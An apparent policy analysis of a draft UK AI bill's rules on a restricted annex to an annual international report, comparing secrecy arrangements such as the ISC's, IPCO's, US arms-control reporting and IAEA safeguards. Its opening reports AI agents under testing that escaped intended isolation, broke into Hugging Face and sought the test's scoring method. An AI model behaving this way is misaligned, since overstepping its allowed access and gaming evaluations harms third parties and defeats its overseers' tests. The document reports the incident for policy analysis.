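In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of its AI agents when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An independent investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, although the testers had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

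Suppose the Bill had already been law and the Home Office had assumed in its plan that a developer can contain a system while testing it, so the danger to outsiders begins when the company releases the system or somebody steals it. That assumption seemed reasonable at the time, but the attack would have disproved it. The attack would also have cast doubt on the idea that a developer will be the first to know, because Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

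A sensible revision would start the response before anyone has identified the attacker. After a serious intrusion that might involve AI, officials could ask every leading developer to check the tests it was running at the time. Most of these checks would find nothing, and companies may come to resent them, so officials would need to reserve them for serious attacks.

In the sample entry below, the attack is real. The plan, the exercise and its results are invented.

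| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Old assumption | A developer can contain an AI system during testing. Our plan therefore applied only after a system's release or theft. |
| What happened | In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI identified them as the likely attackers nine days after the attack began. We learned of OpenAI's role on [date], from [source]. |
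| Revision | The plan now covers systems under test. After a serious cyberattack that may involve AI, we will ask leading developers to check their current tests without waiting for proof of who was responsible. |
| Powers | We cannot compel a developer that works wholly abroad. Four of the six we approached have agreed to answer voluntarily. |
| Exercise | We tested the revision in November 2026 with those four developers. Two replied within the time we had set. |
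| Lessons | The exercise produced nine lessons. We have acted on five. The National Cyber Security Centre will complete the other four by March 2027. |
| Withheld | The time limit for replies, the contact list, the signs that would make us start the checks, and the details of the four unfinished lessons. |

The following year's report should account for each of those four lessons, with the same numbering in the public version and the restricted annex. If two were still unfinished after March 2027, MPs could ask the Home Secretary why, even though only readers of the annex would know what those lessons were.

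## What harm can publication do, and what does secrecy cost?

Under ControlAI's draft, the restricted annex may hold only material whose disclosure the Home Secretary reasonably considers "would be contrary to" national security, international relations or the fight against serious crime. "Would" is fairly strict, because it is not enough for the Home Secretary to think harm is possible. But "contrary to" is loose, because the Home Secretary need not name any particular damage or weigh it against the benefit of publishing.

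Trade secrets are not on the list, so a company that gave the government figures on its research could rely on the annex to protect them only if publishing them would also harm national security, foreign relations or police work.

For any claim of harm, it helps to ask who would behave differently after reading the information, and what damage that would do.

### National security

Intelligence agencies depend on their targets not knowing how they collect information, and a published fact can reveal the method even if the report never mentions it. For example, a minister who quoted a phone call would reveal to the callers that somebody was listening. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call the resulting damage an "adaptation cost". In their example from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return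 to the mass graves and remove the evidence.

The United States accepted this harm in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles. The pictures won President Kennedy support at home and increased the pressure on Moscow. But in March 1963, CIA analysts warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid", according to declassified memos cited by Carnegie and Carson. The agency's director wrote that the disclosures had made it harder for the CIA to collect intelligence.

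A secret AI project could adapt in much the same way. Suppose Britain inferred from a foreign data centre's electricity use that a state had begun a very large training run. If the annual report gave the month and size of the run, the state might install its own generators or divide the work among several sites, and Britain would have less warning of the next run. The harm would be much smaller if the state already knew that others were monitoring its electricity use, or could not afford either change.

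Publication can also help an attacker directly, by describing an unfixed weakness or a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model. Officials who check a draft only for intelligence sources and methods could miss these details, because publishing them puts no source at risk.

Publishing the questions and answers from the government's own tests can also make those tests unreliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have learned the published answers. Or a developer could deliberately train a model on the questions. Either way, a high score would no longer show that the model had the skill being tested.

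Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft addresses this problem by allowing inspectors to test a company's AI system without letting the company watch, and to forbid the company from keeping the test's content or detailed results. The Home Secretary may then disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions", and must ensure that nobody can work out the test methods from them. The restriction applies to any disclosure, so on a literal reading the Home Secretary could not put the details in the restricted annex either. The restriction covers only tests during these inspections, so the minister would have to rely on the national security ground to protect the questions in AISI's voluntary tests.

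### International relations

Allies usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. If Britain broke that condition, the ally might share less in future, even if the published fact was harmless in itself.

British judges considered this argument in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, wanted to keep seven paragraphs out of a judgment because they summarised what American officials had told MI5 about Mohamed's treatment. The paragraphs embarrassed both governments but identified no agents or secret methods. Miliband argued that Britain would still lose American trust by publishing American information. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. The White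 House expressed disappointment, but the two countries continued to share intelligence. Outsiders can't know whether Washington held anything back.

Publishing another state's misconduct may also weaken the rule it has broken. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity shows states that cheating is more common than they knew and makes each violation look more threatening. They studied nuclear weapons, which a country may want because its neighbour is building them. The argument is weaker for AI chip smuggling. A published estimate of smuggling might persuade some governments that everyone cheats, but it could also shame exporters into checking their customers.

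Ministers are more likely to stretch this ground than the other two. Almost any criticism of a government is bad for relations with it, and most of the leading AI companies are American. A Home Secretary could withhold a finding that an American model was dangerous just because publishing it might irritate the American government. Ministers who use this ground should therefore have to identify what Britain could lose, such as a supply of intelligence or AISI's access to new models.

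### Serious crime

On Friday 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions said that some of its online services were disrupted, and later confirmed a cyberattack. The following Monday Andy Burnham told MPs that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Atacul cibernetic asupra sistemului de asistență socială din Marea Britanie*, a summary of the Guardian's reporting, said investigators had not disclosed who the attackers were or how much damage they had done. The government had not identified the AI tools either.

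More detail could have helped the suspects. If they had learned which server the police were examining, they might have wiped it or left the country. If investigators had named the AI tool, other criminals using it could have switched to another. Police also often hold back a detail that only the culprit would know, to test later claims of responsibility.

Burnham's disclosures probably did little harm. The attackers knew what they had done and could see that the department had taken services offline. His remark about speed revealed one way investigators recognise AI, and a careful attacker could respond by slowing down. But the clue is so obvious that few attackers would have needed to be told.

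He was speaking three days after the department announced the disruption, so the greater danger was that he might be wrong. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warned against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. An annual report that mentions an open case should mark its conclusions about that case as provisional.

Other organisations could protect themselves before the case closed. In November the NCSC explained how attackers were combining AI models with ordinary hacking tools. The combined system plans an attack, examines the results and adjusts its next attempt. The NCSC said the attacks targeted familiar weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. A company can respond by fixing known faults sooner, without any details from the DWP investigation.

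The police may never solve a cyberattack launched from abroad, so a rule against publishing anything about an "open" case could keep the attack secret indefinitely. The Home Secretary should set a date for reviewing each withheld case, whether or not the police have made an arrest.

### What secrecy costs

Burnham also told MPs that the government had prepared for such an attack and had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action. By then claimants had been unable to use some DWP systems for four days. The plan may have called for an outage of that length, or for restoring everything within hours. Without knowing which, MPs could not judge whether the plan had worked.

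People who have to respond to an emergency also need information in advance. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the British government "defaults to secrecy too readily". Local emergency planners, councils, volunteer groups and businesses were struggling to get the information they needed. The committee accepted that some secrecy was necessary, but found that fear of criticism could lead officials to withhold information unnecessarily.

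The committee heard from 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the secret assessment behind the public risk register, so its criticism is more persuasive than that of people who had seen only the public version. But it began work during the Covid-19 pandemic, when anger about poor preparation was high. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK Government said it agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report.

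Ministers can sometimes give responders what they need by publishing the conclusions of secret work. In May 2025 the cabinet minister Pat McFadden announced that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment of AI and cyberattacks, according to TechRider.ro's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra Marii Britanii se intensifică pe fondul dezvoltării AI* (2025). Advanced attackers could already exploit a newly revealed software fault within days, and the assessment predicted that AI would shorten that time further by 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Warns Retail Attacks Must Serve as a "Wake-up Call"* (2025). A hospital could use these findings to decide how quickly to update its computers, without knowing how the intelligence agencies had reached them.

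A conclusion without evidence is much less useful when the reader has reason to doubt the author, and allies may suspect that a government is trying to manipulate them. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* reports that allies in the Middle East, Germany and Japan complained publicly when American leaders published intelligence conclusions without the details. A British minister who accused a foreign laboratory of building a dangerous system would face the same difficulty, especially while also asking other governments to sign a treaty.

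Secrecy also hides mistakes and incompetence. In 1932 the British Admiralty feared that arms inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. An enemy could have exploited the shortage, but keeping it secret also let ministers avoid awkward questions about why the stocks were so low.

Publishing an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register estimated that a new infectious disease could kill up to 100 people. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain (House of Lords, 2023). The estimate had been public for more than two years before the pandemic. Outside experts could have challenged it, but they would have needed to see the reasoning behind it.

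### How much do governments over-classify?

Nobody has measured how much secret material the British government could safely publish, and most of the American figures are opinions. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that about half of classified information might be over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

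A 2006 American audit provides better evidence. Government agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the US National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the federal government, checked 1,353 of them and found that 64% met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The agencies were therefore wrong about at least 24% of the sample, and perhaps as much as 36%.

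The audit covered archive records that the public had previously been able to read, so the error rate for new intelligence about AI could be quite different. Nearly two-thirds of the records passed, which also gives little support to the view that most official secrecy is a sham.

Officials have a reason to withhold too much, because they may lose their jobs for releasing a damaging secret but are unlikely to be criticised for withholding a harmless fact. Requiring them to write down the harm they expect from publication would make unnecessary withholding easier to find.

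### When no level of openness works

In some cases there may be no amount of information that is both useful and safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) modelled this problem for two states negotiating an arms agreement. One state promises not to build a weapon, and the other wants to check that it hasn't. The more the second state sees, the more likely it is to catch cheating. But it may also learn where the first state's defences are weak, and decide to attack or build more weapons itself.

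In the model, the first state will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting a secret weapons programme in a given period, and λ is the chance that it succeeds in that period. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheat gains by having the weapon, compared with the punishment for getting caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

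The left side is the largest reward the cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, and discounted. Discovery may come when the weapon is finished and everyone learns of it, or earlier if the other state finds the programme. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 1.5, G is 6 and k is 0.2. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the agreement needs a detection rate of at least 17%. If the chance is 20%, it needs about 56%. Now suppose that any monitoring good enough to detect more than half of secret programmes would also expose the first state to attack. Detection rates from 17% to 50% would still work for the slower programme, but no safe rate would be high enough for the faster one, so the two states could not make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

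Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but he continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents in inspection teams. Full inspections could have cleared Iraq of suspicion, but they could also have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

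When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, they found a way to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories. They later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

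### Does the theory apply to AI?

The theory applies fairly well to a treaty on AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, a secret project could succeed sooner, so other states would need a better chance of detecting it. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might also see valuable software or military work on the same computers. Large data centres are easier to monitor than the software inside them, much as warships were easier to count than military aircraft in the 1920s. Britain and the other powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see them being built. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers.

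Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Governments don't want to give up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but at an enormous cost to their economies. Similarly, a treaty banning all very large AI training runs would be easier to check than one banning only dangerous runs, but countries would lose more by signing it.

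The theory is less useful for deciding what goes into an annual report. An inspector reports to one rival, while anybody can read a document laid before Parliament, so a published report must contain less sensitive detail than an inspection can reveal. But MPs can often judge their own ministers from the number of missed deadlines or lessons not yet acted on, which is of little use to a foreign army. Ministers can also give different information to different readers, which the basic model does not allow, so a restricted annex may work where neither full publication nor full secrecy would.

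### Confidential channels

Carnegie and Carson studied a way to share information without publishing it. A government may want to prove that another state has broken a rule, but fear that publishing the evidence would expose its spies. If an international organisation can keep secrets, the government can give it the evidence in confidence. The organisation then checks the evidence and publishes only its conclusion. Readers who consider the organisation impartial have more reason to believe its conclusion than the government's own accusation.

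The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked partly in this way. The United States was at first reluctant to give the tribunal's prosecutors classified evidence. Once the tribunal had procedures to protect such material, American officials provided intelligence that helped them indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found a similar effect in nuclear inspections. As the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Protection may have contributed to that fall, but other things affected countries' nuclear plans too. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise judged intelligence sharing risky but critical to checking arms agreements.

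The restricted annex could bring some of the same benefits. A company might tell the government more about its automated research if it trusted the annex's readers, and an ally might let Britain use its figures on chip smuggling. But ControlAI's draft weakens that trust by letting the Home Secretary share the annex with "the government of any state" and requiring limits on onward disclosure only "so far as practicable". An American company might reasonably worry about where its data would end up. It would help to require the supplier's consent before material is passed on, except in emergencies.

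A confidential channel can also mislead its readers, because each government or company chooses what to share. The United States might send Britain detailed evidence about Chinese laboratories and very little about American ones. The annex would then make China look like the main source of danger, even if every document in it was accurate. The Home Secretary should therefore record which governments and companies supplied evidence and which refused.

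The annex also has no neutral reviewer. The minister whose work Parliament is trying to judge writes it, so secrecy alone won't make its conclusions more credible. Their credibility depends on who may read the evidence and whether those readers can question the officials who wrote it.

### A harm test for six items

Before withholding an item, officials should identify who could misuse it, how, and what damage would follow. They should also check whether the information is already public, and whether they could prevent the harm by removing detail or delaying publication. The table applies this test to six items that might appear in an annual international report.

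| Item | How publication could do harm | What to publish now | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compute totals | A rival might work out the size of a secret site | A rounded total, if several owners contribute and none dominates | Sensitive sites and the share used for defence |
| Aggregate test score | Very little, unless readers can tell which model achieved it | The score, the number of models tested and the margin of error | Any breakdown that would reveal the test method |
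| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and some answers could help an attacker | The subject, the number of questions and a harmless example | Ordinary questions until AISI retires the test; dangerous ones indefinitely |
| A named foreign developer | The developer might stop cooperating, or an ally might share less | The name, if the facts are public or the source agrees | The name, if it came in confidence and publication would cost Britain access or intelligence |
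| An intercepted message | The sender would change how they communicate | The judgement it supports, if that doesn't point to the message | The text, date and source |
| An open police case | Suspects could destroy evidence or escape | The effects of the crime, and advice to other possible victims | Suspects, evidence and investigative methods, until the case ends or a review date arrives |

Two of these items depend heavily on the circumstances. When OpenAI has already published a report on an attack by its own agents, a minister gains nothing by calling it "a foreign developer". If AISI learned of a similar accident in confidence, the minister could refer to "one of the leading developers", though readers might guess which one because so few companies are at the frontier. If people are still using a dangerous product, the minister may need to name it so that they can stop. The Bill does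 not list embarrassment to the company as a ground for withholding the name.

Delaying publication works best when the harm would come from losing surprise. AISI can publish ordinary questions from a test it no longer uses, because no future score depends on them. But it should not release a question whose answer would help someone make a biological weapon, however old the test is. An intercepted message may also stay sensitive for decades if the agency that intercepted it still uses the same method. Carnegie and Carson note that governments and companies may be comfortable releasing old information, so the Home Secretary should attach a review date to each withheld item.

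Combining figures protects individual companies only if readers can't separate them again. Suppose the report gives Britain's total AI computing capacity as the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Four companies have published their own capacities: 30,000, 20,000, 15,000 and 10,000. A reader can subtract their total of 75,000 and infer that somebody else has 25,000. If the only other owner is a secret defence site, the report has disclosed its size. Readers could also work this out by comparing two annual reports if the total rose by 25,000 in a year when no company had expanded.

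Rounding the total to the nearest 100,000 would hide the site in this example, but also hide real growth from MPs. It might be better to publish a total for commercial data centres only, clearly labelled as such, and put the full figure in the annex. Statistical offices face the same problem with ordinary business data, and commonly withhold a total when very few firms contribute to it or one firm accounts for most of it.

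Test results need the same care. If the minister lists the models that AISI tested and gives the best score for each month, readers can work out the score of any model that was the only one tested in its month. Quarterly figures would usually prevent this.

Officials should therefore compare a draft with earlier reports, company statements and other public sources before the minister presents it to Parliament. But they could misuse the argument about combinations, since almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another. An official who relies on it should have to specify in writing which other facts are involved, where a rival could find them, and what secret they would reveal together.

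## Who decides what goes in the restricted annex, and who reads it?

Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary writes the annual international report and decides which parts of it stay secret. Nobody outside the Home Office has to agree to the omissions or know about them. By contrast, an independent judge or a committee of MPs and peers writes Britain's existing reports on the intelligence agencies. The Prime Minister may then cut the text, but the authors know what was removed and can object.

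### What clause 35 leaves open

The Home Secretary "may" prepare a restricted annex but does not have to. If someone challenged its contents in court, the judge would apply the words "reasonably considers" by asking whether a reasonable minister could have expected the harm. British judges usually defer to ministers on national security.

The draft has no rule on who may read the annex. It also doesn't expressly exempt the annex from the duty to lay the report before Parliament, although a restricted annex would be pointless without that exemption. The best argument that the annex is exempt is that clause 35 refers to "the report or annex", which treats them as two documents. That reading also helps MPs, because the risk assessment and the summaries must appear in the report. A Home Secretary who moved the whole assessment of foreign states into the annex would therefore probably break the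 law.

The draft also doesn't clearly limit the annex to material that meets the listed grounds. It says the annex "may include" such material, but omits the word "only". A court would probably treat the list as complete, since it would otherwise have no effect, but adding "only" would remove the doubt.

Clause 35 would give the Home Secretary an express power to send the annex to foreign recipients, such as the Australian government, if this would materially help to reduce risks from ASI systems. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and any sharing of personal data must be lawful. This test omits ASI precursors, which the rest of the clause covers, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to approve sharing a report on chip smuggling. The list of recipients includes nobody in Britain. The Home Secretary could show the annex to the ISC voluntarily, but would have no duty to show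 it to any MP.

The Home Secretary doesn't have to announce that an annex exists, so MPs might not know to ask for it. The Home Secretary also never has to reconsider whether its contents should stay secret.

Anyone could request the annex under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials can refuse outright to release information that came from the intelligence agencies. For most other material on national security, foreign relations or crime, they must weigh the harm of releasing it against the public interest, a test that clause 35 doesn't require. An applicant who is refused can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, but this can take years, and ministers can veto some of the rulings.

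### How clause 34 differs

Clause 34, on the preparedness plans, has different grounds for secrecy and a named reader in Parliament:

| | Preparedness plans (clause 34) | Annual international report (clause 35) |
|---|---|---|
| What Parliament receives | A summary of the plans | The report, without any restricted annex |
| Grounds for withholding | National security, international relations, the effectiveness of the plans | National security, international relations, the prevention or detection of serious crime |
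| Test | Disclosure must be possible "without prejudice" to those interests | The Home Secretary "reasonably considers" that disclosure would be contrary to them |
| Who may read the secret part | The ISC, and people needed to carry out the plans | Foreign governments and international organisations; nobody named in Britain |
| Notice of omissions | None | None |

As a result, the ISC could read the full plans but not the annex that explained why the Home Secretary had changed them. Suppose intelligence about a foreign laboratory led officials to halve the time allowed for an emergency response. The committee would see the new time limit but have to guess the reason.

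Under the effectiveness ground, a Home Secretary could leave a revision out of the summary of the plans because publishing it would make the plans less effective, yet still have to include it in the annual report. This is unlikely to cause much trouble, because most details that would help somebody defeat a plan for an ASI emergency would also harm national security if published, and the minister could withhold them from the report on that ground.

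It would be better not to add the effectiveness ground to clause 35. A minister could use it to hide bad exercise results by arguing that people won't rely on a plan if they know it has failed.

### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who checks how the police, the intelligence agencies and other public bodies use powers such as phone tapping. Under section 234 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Commissioner reports to the Prime Minister each year on matters including the number of warrants, the results of using the powers, and errors. The Prime Minister must publish the report and lay it before Parliament, with a statement of whether any part has been left out.

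The Prime Minister can cut a passage only after consulting the Commissioner, but the grounds are wider than those in clause 35. They include the country's economic well-being, the continued work of the bodies that the Commissioner inspects, and anything "contrary to the public interest". A Prime Minister could use that last ground to cut almost anything embarrassing. The main protection is that the Commissioner wrote the passage and will notice a bad reason for cutting it.

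The Commissioner also helps to separate the secret material from the rest. In December 2019 the new Commissioner, Brian Leveson, wrote to the Prime Minister that the report on 2018, like earlier ones, was "written in two sections", one of them public. His letter appears in his office's published report, IPCO (2019).

When the Prime Minister removes passages, the ISC receives only those that concern its own work and cover an investigation, inspection or audit that the Commissioner had told it about.

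The Act sets no fixed deadline for any of this. The report on 2017 reached Parliament on 31 January 2019, thirteen months after that year ended, according to IPCO's announcement. The Prime Minister's checks can't explain all of the delay to the 2018 report, because Leveson did not submit it until eleven months after the end of 2018.

### The ISC's own reports

The ISC must report to Parliament every year under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, and it may publish other reports when it chooses. It sends each report to the Prime Minister first. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can make it remove anything that would prejudice the work of the intelligence agencies or the other bodies it oversees. The Act includes no separate ground for protecting international relations, so a passage that would merely annoy another government should stay in.

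The committee must state whether any matters have been left out, and may report separately to the Prime Minister on those matters. A few reports on the most secret subjects go only to the Prime Minister, according to the ISC's *Publications* page.

The ISC tells readers more than the law requires. The ISC's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) explains that the agencies must show how publication would cause damage before the committee agrees to a redaction. The published version is the same as the secret one except for the redactions, which the committee marks with rows of asterisks. If only a number is missing from a sentence, readers can tell that the number was sensitive but the subject wasn't.

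The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* already required the Prime Minister to state whether anything had been left out of the published report of an earlier intelligence commissioner. The ISC then reported only to the Prime Minister, and the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* say this was still the case when the law changed. On declaring omissions, clause 35 would give MPs less than the 1994 Act did.

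Copying the duty into clause 35 would help less than it does in the older laws, because only the Home Secretary's own staff would know whether a statement about the annual international report was true. Under the older laws, if a Prime Minister wrongly stated that an ISC report was complete, the committee's nine members would know.

### The American formula

US law (22 U.S.C. § 2593a) requires a yearly report on whether countries, including the United States, are keeping their arms control commitments. The Secretary of State prepares it with the intelligence agencies and other departments, and the President sends it to Congress. The main report must be unclassified, with classified annexes where needed.

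Two other rules in that section would be useful in Britain. The report must summarise in detail what the intelligence agencies know about possible cheating, at least in a classified annex, so the administration can't withhold a suspicion from Congress entirely. And once a significant concern has appeared, the report must repeat it every year until the administration has reported how it was resolved.

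The 2014 report shows how the public and secret parts can work together. In it, the State Department announced that Russia had broken the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testing a banned cruise missile. The public text did not name the missile or explain how the United States knew about the test. Withholding these details protected American sources, but Russia denied the charge. NATO's members did not jointly endorse it until December 2018, after the United States had named the missile and shown its allies more of the evidence.

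The formula doesn't prevent an administration from publishing too little. In April 2019 the State Department released a public version so much shorter than earlier ones that senior Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded an explanation. A fuller version came out in August.

American officials can disclose that a secret annex exists while revealing almost nothing about it. The State Department inspector general's public web page for the *Classified Annex to the Semiannual Report to the Congress* gives the annex's title and the six months it covers, but none of its contents.

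Congress can also overrule the President. The intelligence committees can vote to release secret information they hold, and if the President objects, the full House or Senate can decide. In January 2018 the House committee voted to release a memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump allowed it. The vote split along party lines, which counts against giving politicians this power.

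### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) produces two accounts of its nuclear inspections each year. The public Safeguards Statement gives the agency's conclusions for groups of countries. The Safeguards Implementation Report, which is restricted to member states, contains more detail, including problems the inspectors encountered. Under the standard inspection agreement, the agency's board may publish summary information about a country's nuclear material only if that country agrees.

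About 180 governments belong to the IAEA, so many people read its restricted papers, and the papers leak. The agency's confidential reports on Iran usually reach journalists the same day diplomats receive them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that supplies information about itself can classify it as confidential. The head of the treaty's inspectorate can also classify it if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that country or the working of the treaty. The inspectorate can publish general information if the member states have approved its release, but it needs a country's express consent to release anything more specific about that country. Other members still receive the data they need to judge whether everyone is complying. A special commission hears disputes between a member and the treaty organisation about breaches of confidentiality.

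Governments let inspectors in because of these consent rules, but the rules would be a bad model for a minister's report to Parliament. If Britain copied them, a government that had helped smugglers obtain AI chips could veto the paragraph about it.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| Report | Who decides what is secret | Who else has a say | Who reads the secret part | Does anyone declare omissions? | What happens in a dispute |
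|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual international report (clause 35) | The Home Secretary | Nobody | Not specified, though foreign governments may | No | A court case or a freedom of information request |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's report | The Prime Minister | The Commissioner, and Scottish ministers on some police powers | The Prime Minister, and the ISC for certain investigations | Yes | The Prime Minister prevails |
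| ISC reports | The Prime Minister | The ISC | The Prime Minister and the ISC | Yes, and the ISC marks each gap | The Prime Minister prevails, but the ISC can complain publicly |
| US arms control compliance report | The President and the agencies | The departments that help to prepare it | Members of Congress and cleared staff | No specific duty | Congress can hold hearings or vote to release the material |
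| IAEA safeguards reports | The agency and its board | The country concerned, on its nuclear material | Member states | Governments and the public know that a fuller report exists | The board decides |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate's information | The government that supplied it, or the head of the inspectorate | The country concerned, whose consent is usually needed for release | Other member states, as far as they need it to check compliance | No general duty | A commission hears disputes over breaches |

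### The Russia report

The ISC's report on Russian interference in British politics shows how a government can delay a document after everyone has agreed what to redact. The committee finished the report in March 2019, spent the following months settling redactions with the agencies, and sent the result to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, on 17 October.

Dominic Grieve, the committee's chair, expected clearance within about ten working days. It had not come by 6 November, when Parliament dissolved for a general election and the committee ceased to exist. Johnson cleared the report on 13 December, the day after he won the election. The new committee did not form until July 2020. It published the report on 21 July, 278 days after Johnson had received it.

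Downing Street maintained that such reports often took several weeks to clear. Whatever the reason, the delay was legal because the 2013 Act gives the Prime Minister no deadline. The committee did not publish without his confirmation.

Johnson took 57 days to clear the report. It then went unpublished for another 221 days, while Britain had no committee to publish it. The Prime Minister nominates the ISC's members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, so a government can delay a report by being slow to nominate them. The pandemic may explain some of the wait in 2020.

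People therefore voted without knowing that, according to the committee, the government had not looked for evidence of successful Russian interference in the 2016 EU referendum. Newspapers still printed claims about the report's contents during the campaign, but nobody could check them.

Johnson's delay is an argument for a time limit. The Home Secretary can lay the annual international report even if the ISC has not been formed. But if an amendment to clause 35 required the Home Secretary to consult the ISC first, a government could again delay a report by failing to nominate committee members.

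### Rewriting clause 35

The sketch below could replace subsections (6) and (7). It combines the ISC's visible redactions with the American rule that secret findings must at least reach the legislature:

> (6) The Secretary of State must prepare a restricted annex to each annual international report and send it to the Intelligence and Security Committee at least 28 days before laying the report.
>
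> (7) The annex may include only material whose disclosure the Secretary of State reasonably considers would harm national security, the conduct of international relations, or the prevention or detection of serious crime.
>
> (8) The report must contain a finding on every subject listed in subsection (2)(a), unless the Committee agrees that publishing any finding on a subject would cause such harm. It must state which subjects the annex covers, and on which grounds.
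>
> (9) If the Committee objects to an omission, the report must state that it objected.
>
> (10) The Secretary of State must not delay the report because the Committee has not replied or has no members. If the Committee has no members, the Secretary of State must send it the annex once members are appointed.
>
> (11) The annex may omit information from a foreign government that refuses to let the Committee see it, but must state how many items are omitted.
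>
> (12) The Secretary of State must tell the Committee which governments and organisations have received the annex under subsection (4).
>
> (13) Each item in the annex must have a review date no more than two years away. On that date the Secretary of State must publish the item or give the Committee reasons for keeping it secret.

The annex becomes compulsory so that nobody can infer anything from its existence. If the Home Secretary produced one only in some years, a foreign government could infer from the first one that Britain had discovered something. In a year with little to put in it, the annex might be a page long.

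#### The risk of leaks

Each new reader makes a leak more likely. But the ISC has only nine members and a small staff, and clause 34 would already let them read the full preparedness plans, which could do more damage if leaked than most of the annex. The IAEA's experience with its Iran reports is a reason not to share the annex much more widely than that. Sending it to every interested select committee would add MPs who know more about AI, but also dozens of other readers.

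The ISC would need technical help to use the annex well. A member who read that a model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities might not know whether the test was any good. Parliament could let the ISC consult the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel or a similar group with security clearance.

The committee's legal remit may also be too narrow. It covers MI5, MI6, GCHQ and any other security work listed in an agreement between the committee and the Prime Minister. AISI isn't an intelligence agency, so unless that agreement covered its work, the committee could read AISI's secret results without a clear right to examine how AISI got them.

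The 2013 Act also lets the committee consider a current intelligence operation only if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if an agency or department provides the information "voluntarily". A department that sent the annex because the law required it might not be acting voluntarily. Parliament should therefore state in the Bill that the ISC may consider everything in the annex and the preparedness plans.

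#### Ministerial responsibility

In Britain, ministers decide whether to release state secrets, and they answer to Parliament for the results. If the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) could force publication and that exposed a source, MPs couldn't fairly blame the Home Secretary. If the committee had approved every omission, it would also find it awkward to criticise one later.

The sketch leaves the decision with the Home Secretary and makes any disagreement public. The Home Secretary would need the committee's agreement only to publish no finding at all on one of the six subjects. This requirement, which a minister might call a veto, would seldom matter because the finding could be as general as "the risk from state actors has risen since last year".

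A published objection would draw attention to the missing passage, including from hostile governments. But the ISC's power over ministers has always depended largely on its ability to complain publicly. In 2018 the committee ended its inquiry into Britain's role in the mistreatment of detainees because the Prime Minister, Theresa May, would not let it question the officials it wanted to hear from. It published its findings and its reasons for stopping.

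#### Foreign partners' consent

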